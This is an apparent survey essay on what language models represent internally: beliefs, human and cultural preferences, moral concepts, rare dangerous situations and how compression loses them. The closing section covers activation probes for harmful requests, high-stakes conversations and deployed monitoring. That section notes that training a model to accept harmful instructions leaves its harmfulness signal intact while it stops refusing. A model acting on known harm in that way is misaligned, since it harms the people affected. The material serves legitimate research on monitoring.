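These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 9%, because the questions differ. But they show that recent models still make many errors on hard tests of belief, and that their scores depend much on how they go about answering. With HOPTRACE, the four models scored almost the same.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that extended reasoning seems to help models with altered versions of familiar tasks. But of GPT-5's 14 scores on modified tasks, eight were perfect and three were zero. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the task as a classic false-belief test, so good results on the standard versions may be partly due to the models recognizing the test.

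Games test whether a model can act on what it infers about someone else. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to get others to hold particular beliefs. They were better at achieving goals about the state of the world than goals about what someone believed. Older models did worse when the goal was a belief about another belief, but newer models performed equally on both kinds of belief.

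In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents that adapted to them. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

In the employee game, GPT-4.1 at first performed well below the human level, but it reached that level when the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. The same instruction also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's winnings, even though its predictions were wrong more often than random guesses would be. A better score in such a game therefore doesn't always mean that a model represents its opponent's intentions more accurately.

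## How well do language models represent what people prefer and value?

A model that tracks what someone believes may still represent little about what that person would choose. Researchers usually study preferences by asking a person, called the annotator, to pick the better of two replies to the same request. They then use a probe to predict that choice from a model's activations.

### What a preference label measures

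An annotator may pick a reply because it is longer, more fluent or more accurate, and a probe can succeed by detecting any of these. This ambiguity affects the 0.76 correlation that Conklin and colleagues found between preference information and benchmark scores.

Researchers can check for simple shortcuts by testing rules such as "pick the longer reply" on the same pairs, or by using only pairs whose replies are equally long. To rule out accuracy as the explanation, they need pairs in which both replies are equally correct.

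A probe that passes these checks may still detect only what most people like. Suppose two customers with late parcels read the same two replies, one offering a refund today and the other promising delivery on Monday. The first customer prefers the refund and the second the delivery. A probe given only the replies must make the same prediction for both customers, so it will be right about exactly one of them. It can do better only with information about the customers. A good test of whether a model represents a particular person's preference therefore keeps the replies fixed and changes the person.

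### A weak signal in Ouro

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested probes on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin trained the probes on 32,000 pairs of replies and tested them on 8,000 others. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two possible final replies to a conversation.

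| Method | Preferred reply identified |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Picking the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Combining length and the overall size of the activations | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.5% |
| Nonlinear network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Nonlinear network that reads both replies together | 65.6% |

The probes therefore detected a weak signal beyond length. If the linear probe is equally reliable on every pair, it provides only about 0.04 of the one bit of information in each label.

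The first version of the paper reported 95.2% for a nonlinear classifier and 84.5% for a linear probe. The classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test, the classifier scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Combining its scores from both orders gave 64.7%.

The linear probe's score was too high for a different reason. Kirin had turned each pair into two examples, one the negative of the other, and some pairs had one example in the training set and the other in the test set. The second version fixed this but cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. This made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Kirin counted all of these as errors, along with 34 pairs whose texts had been identical from the start, which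 lowered the probe's score to 56.5%.

Kirin also withdrew a claim that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. A linear probe can't test this claim. If A and B are the activations for two replies and w is the probe's weights, then w·(A − B) = w·A − w·B, so scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. The nonlinear network that read both replies together did only 0.7 points better than the one that scored them separately, which is too small a gap to settle the question.

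### Is human agreement the ceiling?

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites about 63% agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF and concludes that a probe with about 60% accuracy is close to the ceiling set by human consistency.

The ceiling may be higher than 63%. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular reply with probability q on every pair. Two annotators agree if both pick it or neither does, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 0.63, q must be about 0.755. A perfect predictor of the more popular reply would then match an annotator's label about 75.5% of the time. The ceiling is as low as 63% only if annotators all agree on about a quarter of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The true ceiling is probably between these two figures, so Kirin's 65% may miss a good deal of readable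 preference information.

### Preference probes on pretrained models

Galatolo and Beloucif also trained linear probes on models that had only been pretrained, using 500 labelled pairs from each of three datasets. People chose the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, but GPT-4 did most or all of the rating in UltraFeedback and Nectar. For comparison, the researchers asked post-trained models directly which reply was better.

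| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Probes on three pretrained models | Gemma 3 4B, asked directly | Qwen 3 14B, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 58–62% | 51% | 47% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60–63% | 63% | 71% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 75–79% | 85% | 90% |

The highest scores are for predicting another language model's preferences. Models that answered directly did no better than chance at predicting the human labels, although probes could extract some of the information. The models may have applied a different standard from the annotators.

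The probe results for pretrained and post-trained models usually differed by less than three points, so the signal doesn't depend on feedback training. Memorised labels can't explain the signal on Nectar, because a probe on Llama 2, which was released months before that dataset, scored 78%. Reply length is harder to rule out, because the probes' errors on Nectar often involved replies of different lengths. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest training on pairs matched for length. Neither they nor Kirin reports results for an untrained copy of a model, so we don't know how much of the signal pretraining created.

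Galatolo and Beloucif then used probes trained on 500 pairs to label up to 50,000 more, and trained models on the new labels. On HH-RLHF, they compared these models with ones trained directly on the original 500 labels. With DPO, a common method of training on preferences, an automated judge favoured the probe-labelled version for four of five models. The margin was large for Qwen 3 14B (47% to 29%) but negligible for Gemma 3 4B (38.0% to 37.6%). Direct training needed about 1,000 to 2,500 original labels, two to five times as many, to match the probe-labelled version.

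The gains depend on the training method and on who judges them. With another method, IPO, human evaluators preferred the Llama 3.2 3B model trained on probe labels to the one trained on all 50,000 original labels, by 76% to 19%. The automated judge preferred the model trained on the original labels, by 45% to 34%. With DPO, both the human evaluators and the automated judge clearly preferred the model trained on the original labels.

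### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Preferences often depend on fine distinctions within a category, such as which presents suit a baby shower. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models group things as people do. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s psychology studies, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

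The researchers grouped each model's representations of the items into clusters and compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement reached about 0.55. They also measured how closely the representation of an item, such as "robin", aligned with that of its category, "bird". The correlation between this alignment and people's ratings of typicality was mostly below 0.2.

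The first version of the paper used only token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before a model processes any context. These are a poor guide to what later layers represent. On all three datasets, the token embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.05 for agreement with human categories. The revised version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, added activations from sentences such as "This is a robin." This improved the match with human categories, but the layers that matched best generally did worse than the token embeddings on typicality.

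Next-token training doesn't necessarily erase typicality. Word2Vec, a much older method that also learns from which words occur together, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.44 with typicality ratings. The alignment of two vectors is also a crude measure, and a trained probe might recover ratings that this measure misses.

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress more aggressively than people and lose meaning by doing so. They scored each grouping by adding its complexity (the number of bits a category label gives about an item) to its distortion (the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group). A lower total counts as more efficient, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

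This comparison favours the models because it measures distortion in each model's own representation space. The clustering method, k-means, looks for the groups with the least distortion in that space. Suppose a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a bat at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin with bat, penguin with seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
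| Robin with penguin, bat with seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The second grouping separates birds from mammals and is no less meaningful or compressed than the first. It scores worse only because the model arranges the animals differently. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's space, but it doesn't show that the model has discarded meaning.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) see a principle of efficient compression in human language. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, they found that the same principle can produce categories like people's in some language models, while other advanced models end up with simpler systems.

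### Moral concepts

Moral Foundations Theory, which is influential in psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for these six concerns in OLMo models that had only been pretrained. For each concern, a linear probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with similar topics and structure.

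The models seem to distinguish the six moral concerns while also representing something they have in common. The directions the six probes found had an average similarity of about 0.26, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. If the models represented only that a text was about morality, the score would have been close to 1. Probes for a comparable set of non-moral concepts scored 0.013. The common element could be emotional intensity rather than morality.

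The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups, but there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten.

Probes distinguished moral dilemmas from neutral text with 94% accuracy. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two conflicting concerns explained only a minority of each dilemma's direction, so the representation of a dilemma was not simply a combination of the two.

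Language models generated the sentences in that study, so they may be unusually clear examples. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short scenarios to find directions for five of the concerns, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In seven pretrained models, every direction separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. The authority direction separated them best and the loyalty direction worst. When the researchers added a direction to the activations, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire nearly always shifted towards that concern.

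A model could recognise loyalty without representing how much someone values it. For example, it could detect that the customer's message about the baby shower involves loyalty to her sister without representing whether she would pay for express delivery to keep a promise. These experiments test for the concept, and the questionnaire measures the model's own answers, so neither shows what the model represents about a particular person's values.

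People also agree less about what is morally right than about what is in someone's interests. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on the right decision 65% to 69% of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.32 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.92 when they judged what would be best for the person described. A model that learns from people's writing may therefore get a clearer signal about what benefits someone than about what ought to be done.

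### Cultural and minority preferences

If compression averages over people, it should lose the most information about those who differ from the majority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 language models with people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the models mostly gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. The exception was in Hindi, where some models switched to more traditional answers.

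A model can give uniform answers even if it has learned other views. Suppose 90% of the writers in a corpus answer a question about family duty one way and 10% answer it another way. If nothing indicates who is writing, the best prediction gives the first answer a probability of 90% and the second 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly will still give the majority's answer whenever it picks the most likely one.

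Still, learning the clues that identify a group lowers a model's loss by less when the group is smaller. If a clue fully reveals which answer a writer will give, using it lowers the average loss by 0.47 bits per answer when the minority is 10% of writers, but by only 0.08 bits when it is 1%.

Probes on pretrained models also find preferences in a more diverse population. Galatolo and Beloucif used PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's background, and grouped the preferences by age and location. The probes worked about as well as on standard datasets, though the difference between preferred and rejected replies was much smaller in the post-trained version of a Llama model. But a probe could succeed in every group by detecting qualities that nearly everyone likes. A stronger test would use only pairs of replies on which two groups disagree, and check whether a probe trained on one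 group fails on the other.

They also used 500 labels from annotators aged 18 to 24 in Africa to train models for that group. In six of eight comparisons, these models produced replies closer to the ones the group had preferred than models trained directly on all the group's labels did. However, they measured closeness by text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the replies.

Behavioural tests can also show whether cultural information affects what a model does. In one test, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) compares a model's answer in a neutral conversation with its answer after the user adds "I am from ..." or mentions details typical of a culture. For Qwen-32B, American cues changed the answers most, though the estimates for individual cultures were uncertain. If a cue changes nothing, the model's usual answer may already suit that culture,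 or the model may not be using the cue.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns questions from the World Values Survey into choices between two actions and measures the probability a model gives each action. It then edits the model's activations to move it towards different cultural values without retraining. If such edits work selectively, the model must already have some way of representing values that its usual answers don't express.

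### The model's own preferences

Post-trained models also have preferences in a limited sense, because they consistently choose some tasks over others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied these choices in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers gave each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, let it choose which one to do, and calculated a score for each task from the model's choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

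In Gemma, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the scores at 0.87, and at 0.83 on topics absent from its training. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to 1%.

By default, the probe gave harmless tasks higher scores, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, it gave harmful tasks higher scores. The direction therefore doesn't simply separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text didn't show this reversal. The preferences of the default assistant and the evil character had a correlation of −0.15, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. Gemma seems to represent the two characters'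 preferences in partly the same way.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar overlap between the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses when prompted. The directions common to both are arranged roughly as in a well-known psychological map of human values, which places similar values close together and conflicting ones far apart.

None of this shows that the model represents what its user prefers. When Gemma plays an evil character, that character's preferences drive its choices. When it helps a customer, it may need to represent that she wants a refund while it chooses to offer a voucher. Gilg and colleagues' direction might represent only the preference for the voucher, so strengthening it could make the model favor the voucher more strongly.

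Probes trained on human labels may detect how favourably the model itself evaluates a reply rather than what annotators like, since the two could overlap. Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on task choices. A direction that appears to represent human preferences could therefore reflect the model's own preferences, the reply's accuracy, or both.

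Experiments could separate the user's preference from the model's own by using tasks where the two differ. If a direction represents the user's preference, it should change when the user's stated wish changes and stay the same when only the model's assigned character changes. A direction for the model's own preference should do the reverse. In a model that tries to please its users, the two preferences will often change together, so the experiment needs cases where the model recognises a wish and declines to fulfil it.

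The results may also depend on the model and how it acquired its character. Editing activations in the same way had no comparable effect on Qwen's choices. The researchers also compared Qwen's default assistant with a sadistic character created by additional training instead of a prompt. Probes trained on one predicted almost nothing about the other.

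## When is a rare situation worth representing?

Many replies are worded differently depending on whether the customer wants a refund or a delivery, so a model has many chances to learn the distinction. Some far more important things rarely come up. Suppose a customer asks where her second parcel is and adds, "The baby monitor from the first one gets really hot when it charges." A good agent would tell her to unplug the monitor before discussing the parcel. But if such a remark occurs only once in millions of words, pretraining may do little to teach a model to notice it.

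### Frequency times bits saved

A feature's value to next-token loss is how often it occurs multiplied by how many bits it saves each time. Suppose that noticing the remark about heat raises the probability of the reply's first word, "Unplug", from 1/16 to 1/2. Encoding that word then takes 1 bit instead of 4, a saving of 3 bits. If such remarks occur once in 10 million tokens, noticing them is worth

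3 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0000003 bits per token.

This product doesn't include the harm of missing the remark. A mention of the shop's discount for choir members has the same value if it is equally common and saves as many bits, even though missing the discount costs someone a little money and missing the remark could start a fire. In the reverse water-filling example, extra weight on errors preserved a small component, but next-token loss weights every token equally.

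Harm can affect the product indirectly, because people write about dangers more often than they encounter them. A battery fire leads to news reports and recall notices, which make the subject more common in a corpus. This effect is strongest for dangers that have already attracted attention.

### A break-even calculation

Tiny savings add up over a large corpus. In 15 trillion tokens, the remark about heat would come up 1.5 million times, and noticing it each time would save 4.5 million bits in total. Pan and colleagues describe a two-part message, with the model first and the encoded corpus second. An addition to the model is worthwhile if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

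Suppose recognising the remark and adjusting the reply takes 10,000 parameters. For comparison, a neuron in a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8,000 incoming and outgoing weights. At 2 to 3.6 bits each, 10,000 parameters hold 20,000 to 36,000 bits, so the savings are more than 100 times the storage used. The two would be equal at about 10,000 occurrences, or one in every 1.5 billion tokens.

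The lower capacity figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of facts the models had learned. The higher figure is Morris and colleagues' estimate from random sequences. It hardly depends on numerical precision, since doubling the number of bits used for each parameter raised the estimate only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. With a similar method, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

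| Source and data | Bits per parameter | Bits in 10,000 parameters | Break-even at 3 bits per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 36,000 | 12,000 |

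### Competition for capacity

Real training has no such penalty per bit, so using 10,000 parameters for one purpose means giving up whatever they would have saved elsewhere. At 2 bits each, they could hold 20,000 bits of facts that each come up 1,000 times. Recalling those facts every time would save up to 20 million bits, more than four times what the remark about heat saves. A model that is already full could therefore store the facts instead of the remark, even though the remark easily passes the break-even test. The remark would have to occur nearly 7 million times to save as much as the facts.

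*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar rule for simple networks that learn several tasks at once. It defines a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. The best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth has 0.0099. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks tenth overall. A network with room for nine features represents only the common task's features, and more data in the same proportions won't change that.

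Allen-Zhu and Li tested how competition from junk text affects the facts a model stores. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful information for facts seen 100 times, but only 1.3 times less for facts seen 1,000 times. Putting a special token before the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, so a model can learn which sources are worth storing. Clear labels on safety notices might help in the same way, though these experiments didn't test that.

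### Forgetting between examples

Even if a model has room for a rare feature, it may not see enough examples to learn it. Most training batches won't contain a remark about an overheating monitor. Huang and colleagues found that small networks picked up a rare task whenever it appeared, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote the same parameters. Larger networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it the next time the task appeared, because they had already learned the common tasks well and those tasks produced only weak updates.

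The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, such as comparing pairs of tokens according to an arbitrary order. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also correctly compared pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the order and not just the examples. When the researchers grouped the examples into bunches with longer gaps between bunches, the models learned less, although the total number of examples stayed the same.

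Noise makes rare facts even harder to learn. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) compared small models trained with 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic on web text that contained invented biographies. The models seldom learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, though their loss was only 2% higher. Adding random noise to the gradients of 16-bit models also increased the exposures they needed, while barely changing the loss. The noise had a mean of zero, but it has little chance to cancel out when a fact appears only a few times.

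Lu and Zhang also explain why such differences barely show in the loss. They divided the people in the biographies into nine equal groups, whose facts appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group supplies half of all the tokens that state facts, and the group seen once supplies 0.2%. Models soon learn the frequent facts, so slower learning hardly affects the loss on them. The rare facts make up too little of the text to affect the average loss much.

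### Storing more features than dimensions

A model can avoid some of this competition through superposition, which means storing more features than its representation has dimensions. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space with 4,096 dimensions fits at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more if they overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

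One number can store two features. Suppose a positive value means a customer mentions the choir discount, and a negative value means she mentions overheating. Later layers can recover each feature by discarding values with the wrong sign. If the features occur independently, each in one message in 1,000, both occur in only one message in a million, and in those messages they may cancel out.

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) calculates when this kind of sharing is beneficial. For features that each occur with a small probability p, the benefit of storing one more is proportional to p, while the harm from collisions is proportional to p². As features become rarer, the harm therefore falls faster than the benefit.

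How well such a feature can be read depends on the decoding method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decoder that ignores negative values can recover two features from one number almost perfectly if both are rare enough, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained.

### Dropping rare features or keeping them all

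In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a toy network trained to compress a long list of features into a few numbers and then rebuild the list. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

With strong weight decay, the network stored the most frequent features without interference and dropped the rest. Its loss matched the total frequency of the dropped features. With little or negative weight decay, it kept every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The directions of two frequent features typically overlapped by about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, and rarer features overlapped more.

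With 4,096 dimensions, 1/√m is 1/64. If 100 other features are active at full strength and their contributions have random signs, the interference adds up to about √100/64, or 0.16 of full strength. A remark about heat that activates its feature fully would stand out, but one that activates it at a tenth of full strength would be hard to tell from interference.

Liu and colleagues found signs that language models keep all their features. In four model families, the output vectors for different tokens overlapped less in wider models, roughly as the theory predicts. But they treated each token as a feature, so their result suggests that the word "unplug" has its own vector, not that a model has one for every situation in which someone should unplug something.

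Guo and colleagues found that changing only the width can move the toy network from one regime to the other. Narrow networks dropped some features even when all were equally common. This happens because dropping a feature adds error that depends on the feature's frequency, while keeping it adds interference, which falls as the network gets wider. The width needed to keep every feature grows roughly as E × ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is how many are active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

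If some features are more common than others, the network needs to be wider, and it adds the rarest features last. Common features also get more of the space and have less interference. Without knowing n and E for a language model, we can't use the formula to tell whether it drops rare situations.

### Which features get clean neurons

Some features dominate a single neuron, while others share neurons with unrelated features. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same text in independently trained models. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, ten times as many neurons gave only about three to five times as many matches. As models grew, the matched neurons made up a smaller share of the total but became more selective, while the rest continued to respond to unrelated features.

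To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network makes features cleaner in order of importance, meaning how much each one reduces the loss. As the network grows, less important features become clean too, but a long tail remains in superposition. In larger models, the shared neurons responded more to code and mathematics and less to general prose. A neuron for overheating products might appear once a network is large enough, but the harm those products cause wouldn't make it appear in a smaller network. A feature without a clean neuron may still have a readable direction spread across many neurons.

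### Rare facts in current models

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "long-tail knowledge" for anything that rarely appears in training text, including little-known people, specialist knowledge and languages with few written sources. Models that lack such knowledge often give fluent but false answers instead of expressing uncertainty.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the references and scored them from 0 to 1. Among the 16 models in the main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, while a tenfold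 increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 on average. The results fit an account in which more frequent topics have a stronger signal and larger models have less interference, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

Newer models don't seem to store rare facts more efficiently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and release date made no significant difference after controlling for size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work if they had 10 to 50 citations.

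### What quantization and pruning remove first

After training, developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by pruning it, which removes parameters, or by quantizing it, which stores its numbers in fewer bits. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reviews the evidence on what compression damages. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues reported that compressed networks did disproportionately worse on rare examples. Later studies of language models found that compression hurt performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and in languages with less text.

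Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantizing weights to 8 bits didn't reduce how many facts models held, but quantizing them to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) examined which facts disappear when they reduced the activations of four open models to 4 bits. At the best settings, the loss rose by about 0.08 to 0.21 bits per token, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 10% to 23%.

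They estimated how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question before quantization. Each model lost 43% to 51% of its correct answers to questions that none of the others could answer. For questions that all the others could answer, three models lost 6% to 9% and the fourth lost 19%. The difference remained among answers that a model had given with similar confidence, so uncertainty about the rarer facts doesn't fully explain it.

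Random noise removed the same kind of knowledge. In Llama 3.2 3B, one type of noise and one quantization setting gave almost the same loss on ordinary text, but the noise removed 506 of the model's 777 correct answers and quantization removed 227. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in how much they have forgotten.

Compressed models may also keep a rare word but lose its meaning. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes small, heavily quantized models that still wrote rare words they could no longer define. This may be because defining a word depends on many weakly stored features at once, while writing it depends on fewer and the surrounding text helps, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

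### Rare combinations and new kinds of danger

A rare situation may consist of common parts. Few messages mention a baby monitor, a hot charger and a missing parcel together, but many texts discuss overheating phones, heaters and batteries. Suppose that 1,000 products sometimes overheat, and that the corpus mentions each case once in 10 billion tokens, or 1,500 times in 15 trillion. At 3 bits per mention, representing one product separately would save 4,500 bits, too little to justify 10,000 parameters. A single mechanism for all overheating products would apply 1.5 million times and save 4.5 million bits. It may also work for a product that was never in the corpus.

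Other dangers can't be inferred from what a model has already learned. Suppose a manufacturer recalls monitors because of a fire risk, but only those whose serial numbers end in "KT". Nothing else links those letters to fires, so a model has to store the fact or miss the danger. Li draws a similar distinction between skills, which newer models fit into fewer parameters, and arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out.

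A combination of common things can have effects that none of them has alone. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, but separate advice about cleaning with each doesn't reveal this. People write about this reaction often enough for models to learn it. If only a few specialists had described a similar reaction, a model would need to have memorized their descriptions or learned enough chemistry to predict it.

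Most of the evidence that models lose rare information comes from arbitrary facts, such as invented biographies, scholarly references and trivia. Huang and colleagues' tasks were also unlike anything in ordinary text. These results are a good guide to whether a model will remember the recalled serial numbers, but much weaker evidence about whether it will recognise an overheating monitor. Researchers could test the latter with probes for danger.

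The shop can put the recall notice in the context, so the model doesn't need to have stored facts that it can't work out. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, the quantization settings that removed 10% to 23% of general-knowledge accuracy lowered scores by at most 6% when a short passage contained the answer. With long documents, scores fell by 8% to 15%.

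## Can signs of dangerous situations be read from a model's activations?

Researchers have built probes for harmful requests, lies, conversations in which a mistake could hurt someone, and cases where a model has detected that it is being tested, though nobody seems to have built one for remarks about overheating baby monitors.

Such a probe gives each text a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold its users choose. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold increases both. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection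 rate when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms.

### Harmful requests and refusals

Post-trained assistants refuse many harmful requests, so a probe for harmfulness might detect only that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

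The researchers then took harmless requests and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction may have favoured that answer regardless of whether the model classed the request as harmful.

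Zhao and colleagues report that further training models to accept harmful instructions hardly affected the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore keep the information that a request is harmful but stop acting on it. They studied post-trained models, though, so the signal may not come from pretraining.

Harmfulness may not be a single property either. A post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk more than the refusal direction does. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* also found that different kinds of harm have related directions, but not a single shared one. A probe trained on requests about weapons and fraud might therefore give a low score to a remark about a hot charger, even if the model represents that danger along a separate direction.

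### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe a high-stakes interaction as one in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. The message from the customer with the hot monitor is closer to this than to a harmful request. The researchers had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages and trained probes on the activations these produced in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on about 6,500 examples from six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

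The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best of the language models that judged the text caught 55%. Single words sometimes skewed the probe's scores. It gave a high score to a text about someone collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and a low one once the researchers removed "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores of serious cases.

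Some of the probe's errors came from its training rather than from missing information. Adding as few as 32 training examples of the kind it was tested on improved its results significantly. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to judge the same text.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) compared probes with simpler classifiers on data from the same project. The thresholds were meant to keep false alarm rates below 5%, but were so strict that the actual rates stayed below 1%.

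| What the classifier uses | AUROC | High-stakes cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.940 | 38% |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 50% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% |

A classifier using only vocabulary ranked the cases almost as well as one using the activations. The activations helped more with the cases that mattered at a strict threshold, where they made information easier to use without adding Shannon information. The word classifier's high score also suggests that many of the dangers in this dataset come with telltale words, which a description like "Gets really hot when it charges" lacks.

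### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now use probes in their products. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run a probe on every conversation and use a more expensive language model for only some of them. In an article on OpenAI's security changes, SecurityWeek reported that the company uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates.

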